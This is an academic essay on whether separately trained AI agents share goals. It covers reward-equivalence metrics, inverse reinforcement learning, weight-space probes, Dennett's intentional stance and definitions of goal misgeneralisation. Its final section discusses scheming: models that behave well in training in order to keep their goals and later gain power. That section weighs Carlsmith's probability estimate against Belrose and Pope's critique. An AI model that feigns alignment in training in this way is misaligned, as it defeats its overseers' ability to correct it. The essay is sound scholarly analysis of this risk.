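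Whether EPIC's faults matter depends on the purpose. EPIC was built to compare goals across environments, whereas STARC compares them in one. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a guarantee about regret in every environment, because actions might make no difference in some of them. EPIC's comparison is more relevant for predicting what two agents would do in unfamiliar rooms, but EPIC may not be able to make it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, note that EPIC has to evaluate impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and that a reward function learned from data will give these more or less arbitrary values. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to avoid most such steps, though Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect it.

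### Finding the reward function

To apply any of these tests to trained agents, researchers need a reward function for each agent. They can't use the training reward function, because maze agents trained on the same one preferred different objects. They would have to infer what each agent pursues, usually from its behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify an agent's reward function. First, some reward functions are different notations for the same preferences, as with dollars and cents. Second, the observer may not have seen the agent act in enough environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a place x. It might care only about x, or it might also like another place, y, and pass through it when that doesn't make the route longer.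 Observing the agent in new mazes can settle which is true. If it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it must value y too, and the observer can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. But the proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for one fixed reward function, which is a strong assumption for a neural network in an unfamiliar room. The experiments also couldn't distinguish R from R′, because an agent with a discount of 0.9 would behave the same way under both in every corridor.

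If the agent may be irrational, even unlimited experiments are not enough to identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. With a suitable planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. If a robot drives to the dock, its reward function might favour reaching the dock and its planner might maximise reward. The reward function might instead favour avoiding the dock while the planner minimises reward, or it might reward every outcome equally while the planner drives to the dock regardless.

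Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle what the robot wants. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost no complexity, so the robot that hates docks is about as simple as the one that likes them. A robot that wants nothing may be simpler than either. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the options, so they argue this part for reasonable languages but don't fully prove it. They conclude that observers need assumptions about rationality that behaviour alone can't supply. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that slightly wrong assumptions of this kind can lead to very wrong reward functions.

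For trained agents, we have evidence from training as well as from behaviour. Training selected the robot's weights because they led it to the dock, so it is implausible that the robot plans backwards, at least in rooms like the training rooms.

### What the test takes for granted

The theorem compares reward functions defined on the same states and actions. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls two decision problems comparable only if their states and actions can be matched one to one. Two runs of one training program meet this condition, as do two language models that receive the same prompts and can give the same answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a version of reward equivalence for such language models, in which adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither how the reward function ranks answers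 to that prompt nor the best policy. But a maze agent and a language model have no obvious matching. Someone would have to decide which states of one correspond to which states of the other, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision, which is the grain problem again.

The test also assumes that each system has a reward function. In one sense every system does, because any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Even a bracket model has a reward function in this sense, so having one doesn't make a system goal-directed. If attributing a reward function just means taking the intentional stance, we can use the theorem to check whether two such descriptions are equivalent. But if a goal is supposed to be something inside the system, we need separate evidence that the network contains anything the reward function describes.

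### Goals that refer to their owner

Whether two robots have the same goal can depend on how their reward functions are written. Suppose robots A and B are each rewarded for being on the dock, which holds one robot at a time and is always occupied by one of them. From each robot's point of view, the reward function is the same, because it gives reward when "I" am on the dock. But as functions of the state of the whole warehouse, one gives reward when A is on the dock and the other when B is. Whatever raises A's total reward lowers B's by the same amount, so the two functions rank the robots' joint policies in opposite orders. The STARC metric defined above therefore assigns the two functions the greatest possible distance.

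Philosophers faced a similar problem with beliefs. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realised that he was the shopper. Perry concluded that we should distinguish what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. But they are in the same kind of state, which is why both check their carts.

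David Lewis explained the difference another way in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is, so the knowledge they lack can't be of a fact about the world. Lewis proposed that the objects of belief and desire are properties that people ascribe to themselves or want to have. On his view, robots A and B want the same property, being on the dock, and each wants it for itself.

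Under both accounts, the robots are alike in a way that explains why they behave alike when alone, but neither account implies that they will cooperate. If every training run produced a robot with this goal, the robots would share a goal in Lewis's sense and still compete for the dock. Robots that all wanted dock 3 to be occupied, no matter by whom, would have no reason to compete for it.

A robot labelled "A" that trains alone earns the same reward whether its goal is to get itself, any robot, or the robot labelled "A" onto the dock. To tell these goals apart, the developers would have to add a second robot, labelled "B". If the first robot leaves the second on the dock, its goal may only be to have the dock occupied. If it pushes the second robot off, the developers could move the label "A" to the second robot and see which of the two the first robot then tries to get onto the dock.

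## A thousand small classifiers: can a goal be read from the weights?

Behaviour often fits several reward functions, so it would help if researchers could read a network's goal from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried this on a small scale and concluded that it doesn't work.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clouds in each task, which guaranteed that training would succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The probe did no better than chance on networks that were not in its training data.

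A linear and a non-linear probe both failed. Their failure is informative because, with 1,000 networks, a probe that was right 55 per cent of the time would usually have stood out from one that was guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that they may have used the wrong kind of probe, but they think the deeper reason is that so many sets of weights can realise the same goal that goals have no "unique keys", and most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

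The last step doesn't follow. Putnam argued that hunger has different physical realisers in different animals, but that doesn't imply that a hungry octopus's brain looks the same as a well-fed one's. If each goal has many realisers, a probe has to learn more of them, but it can still tell two goals apart unless they have realisers in common.

### Two hidden units

A very small network shows another way for the probe to fail. It takes one number x, which is positive for points on the right and negative for points on the left. Two hidden units multiply x by a₁ and a₂, and the output adds their results after multiplying them by b₁ and b₂:

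y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x

The network outputs "yes" when y is positive. In one task it should output "yes" for points on the right, and in the opposite task for points on the left.

| Network | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Hidden units swapped | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Signs flipped on the first unit | −2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Opposite task | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

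Swapping the hidden units changes all four weights but none of the answers. The network for the opposite task differs from the original in only one weight but gives the opposite answer for every point.

A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results. If the starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, training will produce the flipped versions of a network as often as the original. Each of the four weights then averages zero under both tasks, so a linear probe can barely tell the tasks apart. A non-linear probe could learn to calculate a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, but it would have to discover that formula from examples. This is harder in a larger network, since even ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

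A reader can identify the task immediately from the last column of the table. Rajcic and Søgaard describe their networks as linear, so multiplying the layers together would give the equivalent of this column. They don't give the number of layers. If the networks had hidden units, the chance result may therefore reflect the way the probes received the weights. If there were no hidden units to reorder, the result is harder to explain, because clouds in different places should usually lead to different weights.

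### What other researchers have read from weights

Other probes have done better. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 networks with various datasets, designs and training methods. Their classifiers could use a short, randomly chosen run of consecutive weights to identify a good deal about how a network was trained. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, used learned summaries of the weights to predict a network's performance, its training progress and the settings it was trained with.

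A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it treats the order of the units. In one comparison in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), a standard network that read the weights as a plain list had an error of 7.39. Lining up the units of the different networks first reduced the error to 4.47, and a probe designed to handle any ordering of the units reduced it to 1.39. The problem persists. *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (2026) notes that small networks that each reproduce a single image or similar signal are hard for conventional classifiers to sort, because their units can be reordered and rescaled.

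*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that symmetric probes can approximate, as closely as one likes, any continuous property that depends only on the function a network computes. The proof covers simple layered networks of one fixed design, with weights in a bounded range. If the two tasks left Rajcic and Søgaard's networks computing clearly different functions, some symmetric probe could tell them apart, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 examples would be enough to find it.

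These successes don't show that researchers can read goals from weights. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) lists identifying a network's training dataset among the standard tasks in this field, but networks trained on the same data can pursue different things. A classifier that perfectly detected training on yellow lines would group together all the maze agents trained that way, whether or not they preferred a green line to a yellow gem. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment has the same limitation, because they labelled each network by its training task. Their networks also had no outcome to pursue, because they only classified points. The same was true of the bracket models.

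### Looking inside an agent as it acts

Researchers can also examine activations, which change with whatever the network is processing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move one step at a time towards a goal cell in square mazes 7 to 15 cells wide. The model received each maze in full as text. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze, cell by cell, from the model's activations.

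The choice of probe mattered here too. On mazes 11 cells wide, a non-linear probe identified 76 per cent of cells correctly and a linear one only 39 per cent. The non-linear probe usually found the goal square but also labelled several of its neighbours as the goal.

The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5 per cent of the time. Of its mistakes in the real maze, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often headed for the goal but was wrong about where things were. Some of these matches could be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. The model's moves were also optimal slightly more often in the real maze than on the reconstructed map, at about 87 per cent.

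Arghal and colleagues also decoded some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about a maze, a probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe was right about the next move only 42 per cent of the time, but it was better at predicting sequences of five moves or more.

This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the goal square, but weaker evidence that it contains a goal, because a model trying to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal square was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. So it is unclear whether the model uses the information in the places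 where the probes found it.

The model's behaviour also showed an interest in keys that the probes couldn't detect. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. The probes could label a cell only as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Internal tests, like behavioural ones, can detect only the candidate goals that researchers think to include.

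### This cheese, any cheese, cheese now

Rajcic and Søgaard have two further arguments that don't depend on their experiment. One is about how finely a goal is specified. Suppose a mouse runs to a piece of cheese. It might want that particular piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the piece, delaying the meal or feeding the mouse first, but finer questions remain after each test. If ten yes-or-no details are undecided, the mouse could have any of 1,024 goals.

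Some of these questions may have no answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheddar.

Two mice can still share the goal of seeking cheese even if only one of them prefers cheddar. The grain argument is a problem for anyone who expects a probe to find a system's goal at a single correct level of detail.

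The other argument relies on externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's surroundings, as in Putnam's Twin Earth case. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They think its goal could still be cheese, just as an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether she knows it or not. If so, even a complete description of the mouse's brain wouldn't reveal its goal.

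But if the mouse's training environment determines what it seeks, every mouse trained there has the same goal, however differently the mice behave elsewhere. That standard for sharing a goal is too loose, and it makes goals less useful for prediction, since "seeks yellow things" correctly predicts that the mouse will run to a lemon and "seeks cheese" doesn't. Externalism also can't explain why the probes failed, because the networks had learned to sort different clouds of points, and their weights determined how they did it.

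### Goals as predictions

A goal might be a pattern in what a system does rather than a particular item inside it. This is Daniel Dennett's view, and Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments point towards it. He contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting a system. We take the physical stance when we work out what its parts will do, and the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed.

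*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. Someone could predict what it will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or simply by working out a good chess move. A second arrangement with a different layout could be predicted in the same way, so both could be trying to win without matching cell for cell.

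Dennett also proposes that a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 1,000 times and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits. If we know where the cheese was each time, we can record "towards the cheese" and then the exceptions, which takes about 722 bits with an efficient code. This saves 278 bits, so the pattern is real even though the mouse breaks it 200 times.

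MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure. They assign a utility U to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then predict that an agent in situation s will take action d with probability:

P(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

where the sum covers all the available actions d′. The number β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. MacDermott and colleagues choose whichever β predicts the agent best. The agent's goal-directedness is the average log-probability of its actions under this prediction, minus the average under random guessing.

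For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which predicts that rate. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. This is the earlier saving of 0.278 bits per choice, expressed in natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

On this view, two training runs share a goal when one attribution predicts both well. The 80 per cent mouse and the perfect mouse share a goal because the same utility function predicts both, with a different β for each. This separates an agent's goal from how well the agent achieves it. But the scores alone don't show whether two agents share a goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

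Whether an attribution predicts well also depends on what the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic agent gets the top score if its own sequence of actions counts as its "goal". In another test, they built policies optimal for reaching any of several squares. As they added goal squares, the policies scored lower for the goal they were built to pursue but still scored highly for narrower goals, because they always headed for the nearest squares. The narrower goal predicts better from a single starting point, but it could fail if the agent started somewhere else.

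Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse would count as seeking it, because wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. But the measure gives every mouse a score of 0 in that case. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence, so a mouse that scores 0 may still be seeking cheese, just as the cat at the empty mousehole might score 0 while seeking a mouse.

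### What makes the predictions work

A realist would reply that successful predictions need an explanation. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. His view is a form of representationalism, which holds that an agent has a desire only if something inside it represents what it wants and helps cause its actions.

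Some artificial systems do meet that standard. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents built around a language model, with goals written in English in a memory file. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went around a simulated town inviting everyone. If two such agents have the same sentence in their files and act on it, they share a goal in the realist's sense, and anyone can read that goal in the files.

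Dennett replies that a pattern in behaviour doesn't have to come from a matching pattern inside. A bird's wing is shaped according to the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured wings that worked, although the bird doesn't represent those principles anywhere. Training also selects for results, so many runs could produce models that reliably head for the dock but share no part that represents docks. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if nothing in the program represents them and each one comes from a separate search.

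The realist can still say that a shared mechanism would make predictions safer in unfamiliar situations. Smith and colleagues similarly think a deception detector will work on new cases only if those cases have a consistent mechanism at some level. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's algorithm might reveal its goal more reliably than its behaviour can when conditions change. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a goal has to be a mechanism.

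### When two attributions both work

Dennett accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what someone will do next. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can make money, and there may be no further fact about whose pattern is right.

The same could happen with two trained agents. Suppose Jones says that agents A and B both seek yellow, and predicts 85 per cent of each one's choices. Brown attributes a different goal to each agent and predicts 95 per cent. Jones needs about 0.61 bits per choice to record his exceptions and Brown needs 0.29, but Brown has to state two goals. If stating a goal takes 100 bits, Jones has the shorter description until each agent has made about 155 choices, and after that Brown does. By this standard, whether A and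 B share a goal depends partly on how many of their choices have been observed. Dennett wouldn't insist on the shorter description, since someone who needs quick predictions might reasonably stay with Jones's.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this sort of choice that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's model. But how well it fits is objective. If Jones's bets on A start to fail, he can't save them by changing his point of view. Dennett rejects the idea, which he attributes to another philosopher, Richard Rorty, that patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder. He points out that astrologers also see patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

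Someone who wants to avoid observers might prefer dispositionalism, the view that wanting something is just having the right tendencies to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with interpretationism, the family of views, including Dennett's, on which an agent has a desire when that desire makes sense of its behaviour. The two differ in emphasis, but both make an agent's desires depend on how it would act across many circumstances, and neither requires any particular internal structure. A dispositionalist could therefore compare A and B test by test, without first choosing between Jones's description and Brown's.

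This leaves some ambiguity, because many dispositionalists define beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A mouse that runs to yellow things might want yellow things, or it might want cheese and believe that yellow things are cheese. An experimenter could give it yellow wax and see whether it stops running to yellow things once it has had a chance to learn the difference. If the mouse can't learn, its dispositions may fit both descriptions equally well.

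## What a claim of goal misgeneralisation presupposes

Many reports of goal misgeneralisation only describe how a system behaved in a test. They don't need a theory of what a goal is, even when the system's behaviour fits two goals equally well. Claims about which goal the system had all along, or about what the next training run will produce, assume much more.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives a definition that assumes very little. It has four parts:

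1. Capability: a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some further training, is enough to make it do the task well there.
2. Consistency: a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without any tuning.
3. Train goals and test goals: a train goal is consistent with the model's behaviour in training, and a test goal is consistent with its behaviour in the test.
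4. Goal misgeneralisation: in the test, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues show why capability matters, using an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed, despite incurring penalties it could observe. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competently. By this standard, some of the original maze results weren't about goals, since an agent can't go to a line that has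 vanished from its shrunken image.

The definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal or to have a "desire" for it. It also lets several goals fit at once. In one example, an assistant learns to book flights by watching which ones a user called Alice picks. It gives each flight a score and books the one with the highest:

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

"Night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. Alice's weights for cost, stops and night are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights in the table were on offer together in training, and the last two are a possible later choice.

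| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights pick the non-stop flight in training. Later, Alice would want the cheap day flight, but the assistant would book the expensive night one.

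Weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 would have fitted as well. An assistant with those weights would disagree with the first assistant only in rare cases, such as when a flight with an extra stop costs between 5 and about 5.005 more. Shah and colleagues call such near-copies irrelevant for their purposes. The difference doesn't affect their verdict, since neither set of weights is Alice's. But anyone asking whether two assistants had learned the same goal would have to decide whether such a small difference counts.

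### Apples and shields

In Monster Gridworld, a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on collecting shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

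Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even when no monsters were left. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had met situations without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields only about as often as a randomly moving agent.

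The short training episodes are consistent with a range of goals, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them. In the test, the agent's behaviour fell between these two. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as collecting apples and shields, which covers most of the range. The agents from two training runs could therefore both fit the description even if one would give up three apples for a useless shield and the other only one.

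Shah and colleagues also require that, in any example of goal misgeneralisation, the agent score close to the maximum on some non-trivial task. The task must be non-trivial because any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards whatever that policy does. An agent in the middle of the range isn't the best at either extreme, so a researcher would have to name an intermediate task, perhaps one in which a shield is worth half an apple. A researcher with enough freedom to choose the task can always find one that fits.

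### An objective inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a higher standard. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour that happens to maximise something isn't enough. The paper also distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose but not necessarily a goal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described the definition of an optimiser as "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as another approach.

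The flight assistant meets this standard because it searches a list of flights for the highest score and its weights can be read. The bracket models don't meet it. Shah and colleagues use a much broader definition, under which an image classifier trained on wolves in snow and huskies without snow can have the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. They treat the kind of learned objective that Hubinger and colleagues describe as a special case of goal misgeneralisation.

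The two definitions differ on when separate training runs share a goal. If a goal is an objective inside the system, two runs share a goal when their objectives match, which we could test with the mathematics of reward equivalence. If a goal is a task that the system does well in a given setting, two runs can share a goal in the training rooms and have different goals in a new room. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that goals as they define them depend on the environment, so a system has no unique "revealed objective". Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour.

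### Five presuppositions

A researcher who says that agents trained in a certain way have misgeneralised, and will pursue some particular goal, is assuming that:

- we can attribute some goal to the agent in the test;
- the agent's goal is separate from its capabilities;
- the goal is determinate enough to differ from the intended one;
- the agent had the same goal in training;
- other runs of the same procedure would produce agents with that goal.

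Shah and colleagues define goals in a way that makes them easy to attribute. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as querying the user at least once before answering, although this could equally be called a habit. Even under this definition, an agent can have a goal in one test and none in another. In the maze, for example, Agent-2875 strongly favoured purple lines, but did worse than random movement when both lines were of a single primary colour.

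Separating goals from capabilities is harder. A maze agent that relies on the green channel doesn't go to a red line, which could be because it prefers something else or because it can't see the line. Shah and colleagues would test for the capability by training the agent a little more and seeing whether it quickly learns to reach red lines. But the extra training could change what the agent detects, what it seeks or both, so if the agent succeeded, we still wouldn't know which had been the problem.

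An agent's goal can be vague and still clearly differ from the intended one. "Move right" and "get as far as possible from the start" are different goals, but neither is "collect the coin", so we can call the CoinRun agents' behaviour misgeneralisation without deciding which one the agents had. In the maze, the intended goal was vague, so whether the behaviour counted as misgeneralisation depended on what the designers had wanted.

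Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the goal an agent pursues in the test to fit its behaviour in training, though the goal does fit in their examples. The one-layer bracket models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol can't have been following that rule alone in training, so their goal in the test doesn't fit their training behaviour.

Goals can also change while an agent is still learning. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave trees alone when few remained. If an observer had attributed a goal to the agent just before the trees ran out, that attribution would have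 been wrong for the same agent later.

Other runs share the goal in some cases but not in others. Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten seeds, the agents collected the coin about as often when it was invisible as when it was visible. But in the maze, changing the seed could change which object an agent preferred, and emergent misalignment often did not recur when the seed changed.

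### Claims that assume less

We need none of these assumptions to report that an agent earned little reward when the coin moved. If we say that it competently pursued something other than the coin, we have to attribute a goal to it, separate that goal from its capabilities and show that the goal isn't the intended one. We need to assume that the goal stayed the same only if we add that the agent had been pursuing this other thing throughout training. The claim "Agents trained on CoinRun learn to move right", in its usual sense, requires all five assumptions.

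Some claims about every training run don't require attributing goals to the model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one about a training method that searches for the levels where an agent does worst. An agent's regret in a level is the reward it misses by not acting optimally there. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, the policy misses at most ε of reward on average under any mix of those levels, including the mix it meets after training. This holds for every run that reaches such a policy, regardless of the policy's mechanism or the goal attributed to it.

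The guarantee covers only levels in the space the designers specified, and existing methods don't always find such a policy. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, these methods usually resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, but they failed when the revealing levels were too rare or when the program estimated the available reward inaccurately.

### Which proxy?

In their cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could check whether the mouse reached the corner or the dish. In their version of Keys and Chests, where only opening chests earns reward, they found it "difficult to define a proxy goal". They suggest that a proxy could give a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η anywhere between 0 and 1. This gives a continuous range of proxies, so they instead reported the average number of keys the mouse carried. The test levels had at most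 three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably overvaluing them.

The choice of η can decide the verdict. Suppose a mouse already holds the one key it needs. The last chest is 2 steps to its right, and opening it ends the episode. A spare key lies k steps to its left. With a discount of γ, the two plans are worth:

Straight to the chest: ηγ

Key first, then the chest: (1 − η)γᵏ⁻¹ + ηγ²ᵏ⁺¹

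With a discount of 0.9, which is much steeper than the 0.999 used in the experiments but makes the arithmetic clearer, the best plans are:

| Reward | Spare key 2 steps away | Spare key 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chests only (intended) | leave it | leave it |
| 0.9 for a chest, 0.1 for a key | leave it | leave it |
| 0.5 for a chest, 0.5 for a key | fetch it | leave it |
| 0.1 for a chest, 0.9 for a key | fetch it | fetch it |

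Suppose a mouse fetches the near key and leaves the far one. A researcher who has named the last proxy will find that the mouse doesn't consistently pursue either that proxy or the intended goal, and may conclude that it is just incompetent. A researcher who has named a proxy that values keys and chests equally will find that the mouse perfectly pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that pursues the second reward in the table would pass both tests, even though it values keys for their own sake.

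Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys the mouse carries, which avoids having to choose η. This count can show that a mouse collects too many keys, but not how much it values them. Mice from two training runs could collect the same number of keys on average but differ in how many keys they would give up for a chest.

### Counting goals

The counting argument assumes more than any claim about CoinRun, because it is meant to predict the goals of future systems from the number of goals that would fit their training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses it to ask how likely training is to produce a schemer, meaning a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour helps it get through training with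 that goal intact. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, that because a model could become a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know of something that steers training away from it. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, knows it is in training and is already coherently goal-directed. His estimate therefore assumes that we can attribute a goal to the model.

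Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get every training example right is:

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Nearly all of these functions fail on new problems, and one picked at random would get about one in 20,000 right. Real networks do generalise to new sums, although if we only counted functions, we would expect training to produce one that fails. An inability to represent bad functions doesn't explain this, because other researchers deliberately trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on their training data and chance accuracy on everything else.

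Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. But the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle.

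Goals are at least as hard to count. After training on a yellow line, a maze agent might seek yellow things, lines, or only yellow lines. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, one of these three goals is right. But "yellow things" could mean things that are bright in the red channel, in the green channel or in both, and then only one goal in five is right. We can't predict from either fraction how many of the next hundred agents will go to the line.

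Defenders of counting say that the count should be weighted by simplicity, because training chooses among settings of a network's parameters and simpler functions correspond to more settings. One common formalisation assigns a weight of 2⁻ᴸ to a goal that takes L bits to specify. A thousand bad goals of 40 bits each would then have only about a thousandth of the weight of one good goal of 20 bits, while a single bad goal of 10 bits would have about a thousand times its weight. In this example, the number of bad goals matters much less than whether any of them is simpler than the good one. The relevant measure of simplicity is the one training actually follows, and Belrose and Pope point out that nobody has established what that is.

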